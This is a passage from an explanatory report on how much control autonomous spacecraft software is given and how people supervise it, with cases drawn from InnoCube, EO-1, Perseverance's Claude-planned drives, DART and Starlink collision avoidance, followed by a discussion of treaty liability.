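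InnoCube's ordinary controller, a short formula that engineers had tuned by hand, came within a degree of its target in only 5 of 13 turns, while the neural network did so in all 13 of its own. This does not mean that neural networks are better than formulas at pointing satellites, because nobody had tried to make the ordinary controller accurate to one degree. Its most demanding task was to point within 17 degrees. Djebko and colleagues reasonably present it as a reference rather than a competitor.

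The accuracy figures have another weakness. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the team measured each turn with the same gyroscopes the controller was using. If a gyroscope drifted by 0.01 degrees a second, the satellite would be one degree off after 100 seconds while its telemetry showed no error. The tests are good evidence that the network can carry out a turn as measured by the gyroscopes, but they don't establish where the satellite was actually pointing.

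If the network had failed, a separate program called the Safety Cage would have switched it off. The Safety Cage monitored values such as wheel speed and rotation rate, which was limited to 20 degrees a second on each axis. With no second controller to take over, the satellite would have stopped sending commands to its wheels and drifted until operators reset it. InnoCube can drift safely because the solar panels on all its long sides collect enough power even while it tumbles. A satellite like this is a sensible place to start closing the trust gap, since a failed test does little harm. The network never broke a limit, so the experiments did not show the Safety Cage stopping it.

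### The Air Force flight, 2026

On 28 July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite. AFRL (2026) gives much less detail than the Würzburg team.

| | InnoCube | AFRL's satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Date | First test on 30 October 2025 | Announced on 28 July 2026 |
| Duration | Up to 15 minutes for each unsupervised run | Within a single orbit |
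| Manoeuvres | Runs of six and seven, plus single turns | No number given |
| Fallback | Automatic switch-off, then drifting | No active fallback described |
| Failures | Unresponsive wheels, but no safety shutdown | None mentioned |

AFRL's watchdog and set of guardrails ran in "shadow mode", working out how they would respond but not intervening. AFRL presents them as ways to ensure the mission's safety, but they cannot have protected this flight. The satellite presumably still had its ordinary fault protection, though AFRL does not mention it. Shadow mode is still a reasonable way to test a monitor, because engineers can count the false alarms before those alarms start interrupting the mission. It made sense to fly Livingstone 2 without the power to respond for the same reason.

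This is very probably the flight that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Both accounts involve a small satellite, a network trained by reinforcement learning, a pointing task with a hazard to avoid, and the same pair of monitors. Hobbs and colleagues also trace their flight test to AFRL's research programme, one of them works at AFRL, and their paper has an AFRL release number. But the match is an inference, because neither account mentions the other and Hobbs and colleagues give no flight date.

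If the two accounts describe the same flight, it lasted between about 21 minutes, since the published data run past 1,250 seconds, and roughly an hour and a half, the time one low orbit takes. The AFRL network would also have had a simpler task than InnoCube's, because it chose directions and left the wheels to conventional software. AFRL's statement that the flight proved the "foundational capabilities" of neural network control therefore goes too far. One test within one orbit shows that such control can work, but it gives very little evidence of how often it would fail.

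### Making the case that a system is safe enough

Someone eventually has to decide whether these tests are enough to give the system control. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* describes a 2022 project that prepared this kind of argument for a satellite that would detect wildfires and alert emergency services. The team first worked out how the system could cause harm. A missed fire could delay help, and a false alarm could leave crews in the wrong place when a real fire started. From these risks, the team wrote four safety requirements for the whole system, then worked out what they meant for the neural network or other learned component that looked for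 fires.

That last step often involves arithmetic. Say the system must report 90% of fires, and 5% of alerts get lost between the satellite and the fire service. The detector then has to find

0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 94.7%

of fires, because a detector that found only 90% would leave the whole system at 85.5%. A simplified case for such a satellite might continue like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible gap |
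|---|---|---|
| The detector finds enough fires | Tests on labelled images | The images come from a different camera |
| Few alerts are false | Tests on scenes without fires | The scenes include no hot factory roofs |
| Alerts arrive in time | Timed runs on flight hardware | The runs assume that no ground contact fails |

An assurance case is most useful for the third column. A test report may correctly show that a detector found 95% of the fires in a set of images. The assurance case must also include reasons to expect that result to hold for a new camera over a different forest, and a reviewer can challenge those reasons without being able to interpret the network.

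For the learned component, the York team followed a procedure called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The team then tested the detector on the intended hardware, connected to a simulated mission, so the evidence does not include a flight test.

The team found the resulting documents valuable for explaining the system to customers and partners and for building their trust. But a persuasive document can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. The people who write an assurance case usually want the project to go ahead, so an independent reviewer is more likely to ask which fires the test images left out.

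## What operators still decide, see and can stop

After a mission's managers accept that software is safe enough to control a spacecraft, they still have to decide how people will supervise it. "Human oversight" covers several arrangements, some of which stop working as soon as the spacecraft is out of contact.

### Four forms of supervision

Operators can approve each action before it happens. They can hold a veto, so that the software announces an action, waits a set time and goes ahead unless somebody objects. They can approve a class of actions in advance, such as "photograph any volcano on this list again if the detector finds heat". They can also review actions afterwards, and change the software or its instructions if they dislike the results.

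Suppose a satellite finds lava at 14:00, its next pass is at 15:30, and its software allows 30 minutes for a veto.

| Form of supervision | What happens before the pass |
|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Nothing. The satellite waits and may lose the image |
| Veto | The software waits until 14:30, then acts, because no objection can reach it |
| Approval in advance | The software acts if the new image falls within the approved class |
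| Review afterwards | The software acts, and people find out at 15:30 or later |

Approving an action and vetoing one take the same time, but if operators don't respond, the action goes ahead only under the veto system. A veto period that expires between passes is therefore advance approval. Designers could start the clock only when the proposal reaches the ground, but then the satellite has to wait for a pass, just as it does when it needs approval.

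A mission can use several forms of supervision at once. EO-1's operators approved classes of observations in advance by sending up goals and limits. At Mount Erebus they may also have had a veto in practice, because scientists had the news five hours before the second image. Passes were about three hours apart on average, so the operators probably had one pass in which to intervene, if only by cutting off all of ASE's commands. According to Chien and colleagues, people on the ground alone still maintained the satellite's orbit and managed its momentum.

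*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) points out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. On EO-1, operators wrote fewer command sequences and spent more time working out what a planner had done.

### A route that people checked before the drive

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove routes on Mars that Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned on Earth. Engineers checked each route before sending it. They therefore approved each action in advance, although headlines about an AI-planned drive could suggest that Claude was steering the rover.

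JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. Claude then plotted a path of waypoints, the fixed positions at which the rover takes up new instructions. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

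The engineers also changed the plan. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided that stretch of the route into shorter segments. Sand is a serious hazard on Mars. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a patch of it in 2009 and never got free.

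The two accounts differ slightly. According to JPL's announcement, the AI used the same images and data as human planners, but Anthropic mentions images that only the people had. Anthropic's version is more specific and less flattering to its own product, so it is probably more accurate. It also shows that the review added information the AI lacked.

Engineers could approve these routes because the terrain would be the same the next day. Once the rover set off, they could no longer steer it, since a signal took about 20 minutes to arrive. Perseverance's older AutoNav software can steer it around obstacles between waypoints, and engineers learn of any such choices only afterward.

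According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that planning with Claude will take half as long. The time saved depends on how thoroughly they check the routes, since studying every metre of a route is much of the work of planning it, but a reviewer who skims may miss a patch of sand. Two successful drives are too few to show how often reviewers would miss a dangerous route.

### What EO-1 reported about its decisions

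People reviewing one of Perseverance's routes could look at the whole plan, but EO-1's operators usually had to work out what CASPER had done from a 224-byte report. Chien and colleagues explain that each report had to fit into a telemetry packet of at most 248 bytes, about two sentences of text.

| Part of the report | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Health | A count that showed the planner was still running, numbers of errors and warnings, and memory use |
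| Repairs | The type and times of the last conflict, the number of conflicts before and after the repair, the method used and the activity changed |
| Unexpected values | Readings that differed from CASPER's predictions, such as free space on the recorder |

In the earlier example, CASPER had to fit images of a forest, a volcano and a lake onto one recorder. The report on its last repair would show that the recorder was too full from 11:40 to 13:10 and that CASPER had deleted the lake image. It would not show that CASPER could have deleted the forest image instead, or which rule of thumb led it to keep that one. Operators could therefore tell why CASPER had to delete an image, but not why it picked the lake image.

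Chien and colleagues left out the alternatives because a plan can contain any number of conflicts and the packet had a fixed size. They also left out which part of the program CASPER was executing, so if the planner had got stuck in an endless loop, the report would not have shown where.

The fuller log files, which did list the alternatives, stayed in eight megabytes of working memory until somebody requested them. To get one, an operator had to name the file and start the transfer at the beginning of a pass. A large file might need passes over several ground stations, and somebody then had to join the pieces.

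This was a reasonable way to save work, but somebody had to suspect a problem before asking for the details. A needless deletion that left a valid plan would raise no warning, so nobody would have a reason to fetch the log. Even the log could list only the options CASPER had considered. In the example, it might well have left out the best plan, which was to delay the extra transmission by two minutes.

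To replay the recorded repairs on a testbed, engineers had to start the ground planner with the same number of conflicts as the planner in orbit.

### Two faults that took weeks to explain

The two most serious faults that Chien and colleagues describe happened between passes. Neither began with a decision, so reports on CASPER's decisions could not have explained them.

In November 2003, EO-1's data recorder switched itself off near the end of an observation that ASE was controlling. The team analysed the telemetry and repeated the observation on a testbed. It agreed to resume flight tests after three weeks even if it had found no cause. It also prepared an observation of a ground station so that it would have live telemetry if the fault came back.

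The engineers found the cause after two and a half weeks. On the testbed, the processor had been 80% busy at the end of an observation, but on the satellite it was 100% busy. This kept a routine memory check from running, and after eight seconds without it, fault protection switched off the recorder. The available documentation did not mention this response, and the engineers discovered it only by reading the code. Since a short delay to the memory check was harmless, they changed the response to record an error and leave the power on.

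The planner's crash in January 2005 was harder to explain because the satellite had apparently been idle. The engineers could not find the cause in the telemetry or reproduce the crash on the ground. They eventually found the cause by reviewing the changes in that version of the software. A new program that summarised scientific data was writing its results into CASPER's memory.

This time the operations team suggested going back to autonomous operation after two weeks, whether or not the crash had been explained. The team had seen about 800 successful observations over roughly a year, and another crash would probably only have returned EO-1 to its normal control system.

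### When an operator's command upset the plan

On 31 January 2005, an operator intervention caused the software to go wrong. Tran and colleagues report that mission planners had arranged an extra contact with EO-1 without going through CASPER. Operators had to reach the satellite without a signal to guide them and switch on its transceiver manually.

CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on, or from on to off. The next scheduled contact began with a command to switch it on.

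| Event | Transceiver | Effect on CASPER's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra contact | Off | The next contact fits the plan |
| Operators switch the transceiver on | On | The next contact would switch on a transceiver that is already on, which counts as a conflict |
| CASPER repairs the plan | On | CASPER deletes the next contact |
| Operators switch the transceiver off | Off | The conflict is gone, but the contact remains deleted |
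| Time of the next contact, some hours later | Off | The satellite does not start the contact sequence |

The operators had left the transceiver as they found it, and later contacts were unaffected. But nothing in CASPER's plan showed that they would switch the transceiver off again, so CASPER had already acted as if it would stay on. CASPER did not restore the deleted contact because adding an activity so close to its start time was risky.

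The engineers removed the constraint from the model after judging that this posed no risk to the satellite. This solved the problem for the transceiver, but operators could cause a similar one by changing anything else the planner tracks. Tran and colleagues suggest that a planner could delay repairs until they are necessary. That would have worked here, because the conflict disappeared by itself. If the conflict had been real, waiting would have left fewer ways to fix it.

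Operators could also send an urgent request through the planner, or pause the planner before they step in. Both take time, and going through the planner is a bad idea if the planner itself has gone wrong. An override therefore has to be designed so that the planner receives the spacecraft's new state, and ideally so that operators can also specify how long that state will last.

The deleted activity in this case was a ground contact, one of the operators' chances to see and command the satellite. On EO-1, losing one contact could lengthen the gap between contacts from 170 minutes to 350. On a deep-space mission with one contact a week, it would leave operators without contact for two weeks. Designers can prevent this by not allowing the planner to delete certain contacts.

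### The case for approving actions in advance

Out of contact, people can supervise only through limits they set beforehand and records they read later. Whether that is enough depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Some events end before operators could reply.
2. Operators can specify acceptable responses beforehand.
3. Onboard limits keep errors recoverable.
4. Operators can later reconstruct decisions and correct them.

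If all four hold, approval in advance looks like adequate supervision.

Engineers first introduced autonomy for events too brief for the ground to respond to, according to a keynote at the guidance and control conference EuroGNC (2026). But missions also delegate decisions that could wait, such as EO-1's second image of Erebus and Curiosity's choice of rocks. A critic could fairly say that such missions give up supervision to save money or effort. Saving effort can be a good enough reason when a mistake would do little harm, but then the limited harm justifies the delegation, not a lack of time. Missions should keep ground approval for decisions that are both important and able to wait.

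Specifying acceptable responses is harder, because people can write rules only for situations they have imagined. A planner can also combine permitted steps into a plan nobody has seen, so operators who approve its constraints have not approved every plan it might produce. Supporters can answer that operators don't need to foresee every good plan if they can rule out the harmful ones, and that they can allow a narrower range of plans when more is at stake. In Dynamic Targeting, engineers could inspect every angle the software might choose. On EO-1 they accepted a far larger range of plans, since a poor one usually meant losing an image. This answer works less well for a landing, where an unforeseen situation may leave no harmless action available.

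Onboard limits can fail, as on Hitomi, when the error that causes a bad decision also keeps the check from catching it. A check with its own sensor and a generous margin is much less likely to fail this way, but engineers have to show that it works for each spacecraft and each kind of error.

Later review comes too late to change the decision being reviewed, and EO-1's records show how incomplete the evidence can be. But when software makes a choice hundreds of times a year, supervisors mostly need to correct the next one. They can do so only if designers plan the records early. As an article about missile defence in The Space Review put it, "Auditability is a design property, not an overlay". CASPER's packet had room left for perhaps six to twelve more values, which would hardly have covered the alternatives at each choice.

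The last two premises also depend on each other, because learning from a mistake helps a mission only if the spacecraft survives it.

### DART, April 2005

NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) is a good test of both. The 2005 spacecraft was supposed to approach a working satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre near it for several hours without help from the ground. A different mission, also called DART, guided itself into the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, as The Planetary Report recounts.

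NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that DART could not receive commands, which its designers considered consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. Most of its software was a timed sequence of fixed commands adapted from a rocket, so it was closer to automation than to autonomy by the definitions used for EO-1. Its operators had approved everything in advance and could only watch after launch.

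DART launched on 15 April and came near MUBLCOM about eight hours later. Operators had already noticed something odd about its navigation. It then began using far more fuel than expected, and they could see that the mission would probably end early.

The trouble began when DART's estimated position differed too much from its measured one, and the software restarted the estimate from a satellite navigation receiver. That receiver's measurement of speed was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. Over three minutes, an error of that size would shift the estimated position by

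0.6 × 180 = 108 metres

if nothing corrected it. The software gave its own estimates too much weight, so they drifted away from the measurements again and triggered another restart. This happened about every three minutes for the rest of the mission, and DART kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that were partly imaginary.

The team knew about the receiver's error but had never installed the correction. The team's simulator modeled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect, so ground tests did not reveal the problem. Engineers had also changed the weighting shortly before launch and, under schedule pressure, did not test the change properly.

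A more accurate sensor was meant to take over near MUBLCOM. To switch on its distance measurements, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. It missed by less than two metres. From then on the sensor gave the direction to MUBLCOM accurately but not the distance, so DART could steer straight at the satellite without measuring how close it was.

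| At the moment of collision | DART's calculation | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to MUBLCOM | 130 metres | None |
| Speed | 0.3 metres a second, moving away | 1.5 metres a second, moving closer |

DART's collision avoidance system came on 83 seconds before the impact. At 1.5 metres a second, DART would have covered about 125 metres in that time. Even the weak thrusters in the earlier inspection example could have stopped it in 112.5 metres if they had fired in the right direction. But the system used the same navigation data as the rest of the software, so it could not act effectively. Hitomi's Sun check failed in the same way 11 years later.

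The claim that onboard limits keep errors recoverable therefore did not hold for the collision. It was by luck that both spacecraft stayed in orbit and MUBLCOM recovered after an automatic reset. DART's fuel limit did take effect. Nearly four minutes after the collision, the software calculated that the fuel was almost gone and moved DART into an orbit from which it would soon fall back to Earth. About 30% of the fuel remained, because the software had overestimated fuel use.

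Investigators used telemetry, hardware tests and simulations to work out how far DART had missed the sphere and to show that the original weighting would have broken the cycle of restarts. But DART would not fly again, so they could not use these findings to correct its later decisions. The mission had cost $110 million and met none of its 14 objectives for flying near another satellite.

*NASA Releases Summary of DART Mission Mishap* reports that NASA published a ten-page summary and withheld the full 70-page report, which it said contained information restricted by export rules. Other engineers could therefore learn only some of the report's lessons. The summary does include the most useful recommendation, that a spacecraft approaching another should have a collision sensor completely independent of its main navigation.

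DART's operators saw signs of trouble up to three hours before the collision, but they could not intervene because the spacecraft had no command receiver. With one, they could have told DART to back away during a pass. They might not have done so, since they were worried about fuel and did not know even afterwards that DART had hit anything. But an order to retreat when navigation kept restarting would not have required anyone to predict a collision. The designers gave up a veto that would have been easy to keep and relied on an onboard limit that they had not made independent, so DART does not show that advance approval always fails.

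### Few people and many satellites

DART's operators were watching one spacecraft, but companies that run large fleets want each person to supervise many. Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit* uses the robotics term "fan out" for the number of autonomous systems one person can oversee. In its example, an operator with ten camera drones has a fan out of ten.

Fan out depends on the form of supervision. Imagine a fleet of 1,000 satellites that each make 100 observations a week, as EO-1 did. If people approved every observation and spent a minute on each, they would need

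1,000 × 100 / 60 ≈ 1,667 hours a week

which is full-time work for about 42 people. A team of five would have about seven seconds for each decision. They could press a button in that time, but they could hardly judge whether an image was worth taking.

Five operators is a realistic number. White (2026), reporting from a small-satellite conference, describes an executive of the satellite company Eutelsat discussing a cut from more than 50 operators to five, and customers' distrust of such thin staffing. Their distrust is reasonable, because a team that can handle the average workload may be overwhelmed when many satellites fail at once. If each of the 1,000 satellites needs half an hour of attention once a month, the work comes to about 17 hours a day, which five people can share. But if a faulty software update puts 200 satellites into safe mode at once, the recoveries take 100 hours even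 at half an hour each, or 20 hours per operator. Satellites in a fleet often share software and parts, so their faults are likely to come in groups.

Operators also cannot leave a satellite unmonitored for too long. An ESA study of autonomy and workload found that they always need to know where it is, what it plans to do and how it is performing. The study identified collision avoidance as the critical task because it requires monitoring at some minimum frequency. A satellite may have less information about nearby debris than operators on the ground, who in turn need to know its planned thrust.

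Reviewing decisions afterwards is cheaper, but a small team can read only a sample. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the fleet makes 100 wrong decisions a week. A team that checks 300 decisions at random has a 74% chance of finding none of them:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

Operators would do better to review unusual cases first, such as a blocked command or the deletion of an important image. They would still need to check a few other cases at random, since the software may fail to flag its own mistakes.

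Reliable software can also make its supervisors less careful. Experiments with other kinds of automation suggest that the more of a job a machine does, the worse people tend to perform when it fails. There is less evidence from people who operate spacecraft. Smith, Mott and Williams, for example, interviewed five professionals for their study of the trade-offs of autonomy for space robots.

Chien and colleagues report that the EO-1 team at first monitored every aspect of ASE, then treated it much like conventional operations, and later moved towards running it unattended. Some of its developers became more cautious over time, while the flight operators were often more willing to push the software. The operators had seen it work hundreds of times, so their confidence was probably justified in large part. But operators who trusted it too much would feel just as confident, and a long run of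 success is not enough to tell whether their confidence is justified.

Halliwell (2026), a partner in a space investment firm, argues in *AI is ready to run spacecraft* for more delegation because growing fleets will become too difficult for people to run. He would have operators set the rules, review anomalies and step in when necessary. He is right that nobody can approve every action of a large fleet. But an operator can step in only if the satellite is in contact and somebody has noticed the problem, and both become less likely as each operator oversees more satellites.

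Before cutting its staff, a company could measure how many satellites its operators can supervise. It could put simulated faults among the real alerts, as examiners do when they train pilots, and record how many the operators catch and how long they take. Five people might find a simulated navigation error in ten minutes on a quiet day but miss it when 200 other alerts arrive.

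## Decisions that affect other operators and countries

When EO-1 dropped an image of Stromboli, only the people who had requested it lost anything. But a satellite that changes its orbit may end up in the path of another operator's satellite, and one that chooses what to photograph may photograph people who have no say in the mission. These outsiders did not approve the flight rules and cannot command the software to stop, so the operator's tolerance for mistakes is a poor guide to how much it should delegate to the software.

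The largest example is Starlink, SpaceX's fleet of nearly 10,000 internet satellites. Each one plans its own manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

### How a Starlink satellite decides to move

Collision avoidance starts on the ground. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron compares operators' predicted satellite paths with its catalogue of objects in orbit. When another object is predicted to come within a set volume around a satellite's path, the squadron issues a warning called a conjunction data message. It gives both objects' predicted positions and velocities at their closest approach, and the uncertainty in each.

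*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and other engineers from NASA and companies including SpaceX, explains how the satellites use these warnings. The volume of space screened around each satellite is deliberately large, so the satellite also receives data on objects it would meet only if it changed course. It can then test a possible manoeuvre without asking the ground.

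About every ten minutes, the software predicts the satellite's path for the next 48 hours. If the satellite will drift out of its assigned position, the software plans a manoeuvre to correct this. It then checks the path against the warnings. If the risk of a collision is too high, it changes the path and checks again until the risk is low enough. During the last 12 hours before a planned manoeuvre, only the collision avoidance software may change the plan.

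The decision depends on the probability of a collision. In a simplified case where the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the line of approach,

probability ≈ R² / (2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the predicted distance between the objects, σ is the uncertainty in that distance, and R is the sum of their radii. R must be much smaller than σ. SpaceX (2026) reports that its satellites move when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. The table uses invented distances and an R of 10 metres.

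| Predicted distance | Uncertainty | Probability of collision | At the industry standard | At Starlink's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 200 metres | 1 in 2,500 | Move | Move |
| 500 metres | 200 metres | 1 in 18,000 | Stay | Move |
| 500 metres | 100 metres | 1 in 54 million | Stay | Stay |

In the last row, halving the uncertainty removes the need for a manoeuvre, even though the predicted distance is the same. Good tracking therefore saves fuel as well as preventing collisions.

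After choosing a manoeuvre, the satellite sends the new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity, and SpaceX publishes the predicted path. According to Hejduk and colleagues, a satellite in its working orbit typically manoeuvres within about five hours of settling the plan. Screenings are eight hours apart, so the satellite may have moved before the next one.

Starlink's collision avoidance only partly counts as acting before the ground knows. Computers on the ground detect the close approach, but the satellite can choose its response before any person has read the warning. Hejduk and colleagues argue that where the calculation runs matters less than whether other operators learn the plan in time.

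### More than 200,000 manoeuvres in six months

SpaceX reports twice a year to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses its satellites. In its filing of 1 July 2026, it reported 207,152 collision avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about 1,140 a day across the fleet, or one every eight to ten days for each satellite.

This does not mean that SpaceX narrowly avoided 207,152 collisions. If each encounter had carried a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, doing nothing would have caused

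207,152 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.06 collisions

on average, or about one every eight years. The true figure was probably higher, because that is the lowest probability at which the satellites normally move. SpaceX does not list the risk of each encounter.

The count has grown from 148,696 in the previous six months, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, and from just over 25,000 in the six months to May 2023, according to *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*. But the fleet has also grown, and SpaceX has lowered its threshold for maneuvering. De Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* (2025), warned that the lower threshold made it hard to tell from the counts how dangerous the orbits had become.

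In 22 cases, a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended.

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate predictions | 5 |
| Warning delayed by an outage of the website that distributes the data | 3 |
| Another operator's satellite was manoeuvring, with inaccurate or missing predictions | 2 |

SpaceX says all 22 cases involved poor or late data and none involved a bad choice by the software. The company classified the cases itself, but the pattern is plausible because comparing a path with a list of warnings is much easier than predicting where a poorly tracked object will be.

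SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a close call in late 2025. Another operator's satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours before the pass, it manoeuvred without notice, which cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX detected the change using its satellites' star trackers, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour.

SpaceX suggests that the response might have failed if it had required human approval. The argument is weak for this one encounter, because a few minutes of review would still have left about four hours. It is much stronger for the whole fleet, because reviewing 1,140 manoeuvres a day at five minutes each would take 95 hours of work.

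### When both satellites dodge

A manoeuvre that would be safe if only one satellite moved can cause a collision if the other moves too. Suppose satellite A is due to pass 50 metres above satellite B. Both have other traffic above them, so A plans to descend 500 metres and B 450. Both would then be 450 metres below B's original path and could collide.

| Who moves | Height of A | Height of B | Vertical gap |
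|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 metres | 0 | 50 metres |
| Only A | −450 metres | 0 | 450 metres |
| Only B | 50 metres | −450 metres | 500 metres |
| Both | −450 metres | −450 metres | 0 |

Each satellite checks its plan against the other's published path and finds the plan safe. Both programs calculate correctly, but they need access to each other's plans. A stricter threshold would not help, because each program calculates a gap of at least 450 metres.

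The ordinary screening service is too slow to coordinate late manoeuvres between operators. In a small-satellite conference paper, Newman says operators need 16 hours to share a planned manoeuvre, allowing for a missed screening. If two fleets both decide to manoeuvre within 12 hours of an encounter, they could move before either has seen the other's plan.

Hejduk and colleagues compare the danger of two satellites moving into each other to the 2009 collision between the American satellite Iridium 33 and the Russian satellite Cosmos 2251, which produced a great deal of debris. The collision shows the damage a failure of coordination can cause, but the comparison is misleading in one respect, because Cosmos 2251 had stopped working years earlier and could not have dodged.

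### The agreement between NASA and SpaceX

The simplest way to coordinate avoidance maneuvers is for only one operator to move its spacecraft. Under a Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement that NASA and SpaceX signed in January 2021, Starlink satellites move and NASA's spacecraft keep to their planned paths unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise.

Keeping to a path does not prevent NASA from changing its orbits for other reasons. But if a NASA mission needs an unscreened manoeuvre within 24 hours, NASA must contact SpaceX and supply new warning data. For emergency changes, NASA agrees to give at least eight hours' notice. SpaceX supplies predicted paths at least three times a day and reports any satellite that can no longer manoeuvre.

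There are exceptions for launch problems and for faults in a Starlink satellite's guidance or propulsion, when NASA may have to move instead. For example, SpaceX lists Starlink-34343, which failed on 29 March 2026, as out of contact and unable to control its orientation for collision avoidance.

The agreement is a limited safeguard. It covers only two operators, and either can withdraw with 180 days' notice. Both promise "reasonable efforts" rather than results. The agreement creates no new claims for damages, though both sides agree to help investigate any accident or close call. Hejduk and colleagues call it effective, but they doubt that one party could take on every manoeuvre once several large fleets are avoiding collisions automatically.

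SpaceX divides the work differently with some operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite while the encounter is still far off, and Starlink takes over as the encounter gets closer. If the other operator fails to act, or reduces the risk only partly, the Starlink satellite can still move. This fallback works as long as both operators know when responsibility passes to Starlink.

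### Starling's test with Starlink

Starling is a group of four small NASA satellites, launched in July 2023, that plan their own manoeuvres. According to SpaceNews, NASA originally planned to fly them at the same altitude as some Starlink satellites, but then decided on an orbit 10 kilometres higher. The two fleets were still close enough that NASA and SpaceX had reason to build a better way of coordinating.

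Under the plan Hejduk and colleagues describe, a ground computer would compare new paths with those of the other participating satellites and return warnings in less than a minute, rather than at the next eight-hourly screening. For each dangerous encounter, an operator could claim or refuse the duty to move. If one operator refused, for example because its satellite had a fault, the other would know that it had to act.

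The team had considered accepting only paths that caused no dangerous encounters, so that whoever submitted a conflicting path second would have to change it. This rule would penalise operators who update their predictions often, and others could avoid work by updating rarely. Operators could also avoid work if manoeuvres were claimed voluntarily. If one operator needs 24 hours to prepare a manoeuvre and the other needs 12, the faster one can wait until the slower one has to commit itself. Hejduk and colleagues want licensing authorities to set guidance on sharing the work and check the records afterwards.

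For the experiment, the team planned to lower the threshold so that harmless encounters would trigger the process. People would monitor the process, could stop it, and would handle any serious encounter manually.

In March 2025, NASA announced that Starling had accepted the duty to move, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre on its own, "resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite". On a page revised in March 2026, NASA describes the event as a "conjunction simulation test", which suggests that the satellites were in little or no danger. A harmless encounter was the right choice for a first test. The manoeuvre shows that the steps can work together, but it is the only one NASA reports, and NASA gives no failure rate. NASA did not say in the announcement whether a person or a program accepted the duty.

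NASA had planned to run the screening on its own software, but SpaceX built the service that the two eventually used. SpaceX now offers a free screening platform to other operators. Free screening may encourage them to share their plans, but a company that operates most of the satellites involved would also hold many of the records needed to settle a dispute.

### What the space treaties require

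The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Under Article VI, the activities of non-governmental bodies require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate country. The treaty does not define supervision or mention software.

Article VII makes a country liable for damage that a space object causes to another country or its people if it launched the object, paid for or arranged the launch, or provided the territory or facility for the launch. Several countries can therefore be liable for one satellite.

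Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching country must pay for damage a satellite causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, whether or not anyone was careless. If the satellite damages another country's satellite in orbit, the launching country must pay only if the damage was due to its own fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible".

The Convention does not cover damage that a launching country's satellite does to that country's own nationals. If DART had destroyed MUBLCOM in 2005, for example, US law would have governed any claim, because both spacecraft were American. The same applies if a Starlink satellite hits a purely American NASA spacecraft.

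Neither the United States nor Russia brought a claim under the Convention after the 2009 collision. The best-known claim concerned the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Because the damage was on land, Canada did not have to prove fault. Lawyers therefore have little precedent for deciding what counts as fault in orbit, even for collisions in which people made every decision.

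### Is advance approval continuing supervision?

An operator that approves a class of manoeuvres in advance is supervising its satellite, but Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty places the duty to supervise on the country. Whether the company watches each manoeuvre does not determine how well the government meets that duty.

The case for accepting advance approval starts with the wording of Article VI, which requires "continuing" supervision of activities. Running a fleet for ten years is an activity, and each small change of orbit is only part of it, so "continuing" can be read as throughout the mission rather than at every moment. No government approves individual manoeuvres chosen by people either. Instead, a government can license the fleet, set conditions, require reports and change the licence if something goes wrong.

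The Outer Space Treaty requires supervision as well as authorisation, so supervision must add something to the original approval. A company may change its software many times after receiving a licence. If the regulator knows only that the satellites avoid collisions automatically, it may not notice when a new version behaves differently. SpaceX's twice-yearly reports help, but the company writes them itself, and the FCC cannot reconstruct individual manoeuvres from the totals they give.

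Advance approval alone is therefore probably not enough, but it can form part of continuing supervision if the government receives useful records and can act on them. The audit that Hejduk and colleagues propose would provide some of these records. A regulator could see which operator claimed each duty, whether its satellite moved and how often it refused. It could then investigate unusual patterns without approving a thousand manoeuvres a day.

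### Fault when software chose the manoeuvre

The Liability Convention refers to fault by countries and persons, so a program cannot be at fault under it. A claimant would have to find a human decision that led to the program's choice.

| What led to the collision | Where to look for fault |
|---|---|
| The software contained an error | How engineers tested it, and who approved it for flight |
| The risk was below the threshold, so neither satellite moved | Who set the threshold, and whether it was reasonable |
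| Both satellites moved | Whether one operator broke an agreement, or why they had none |
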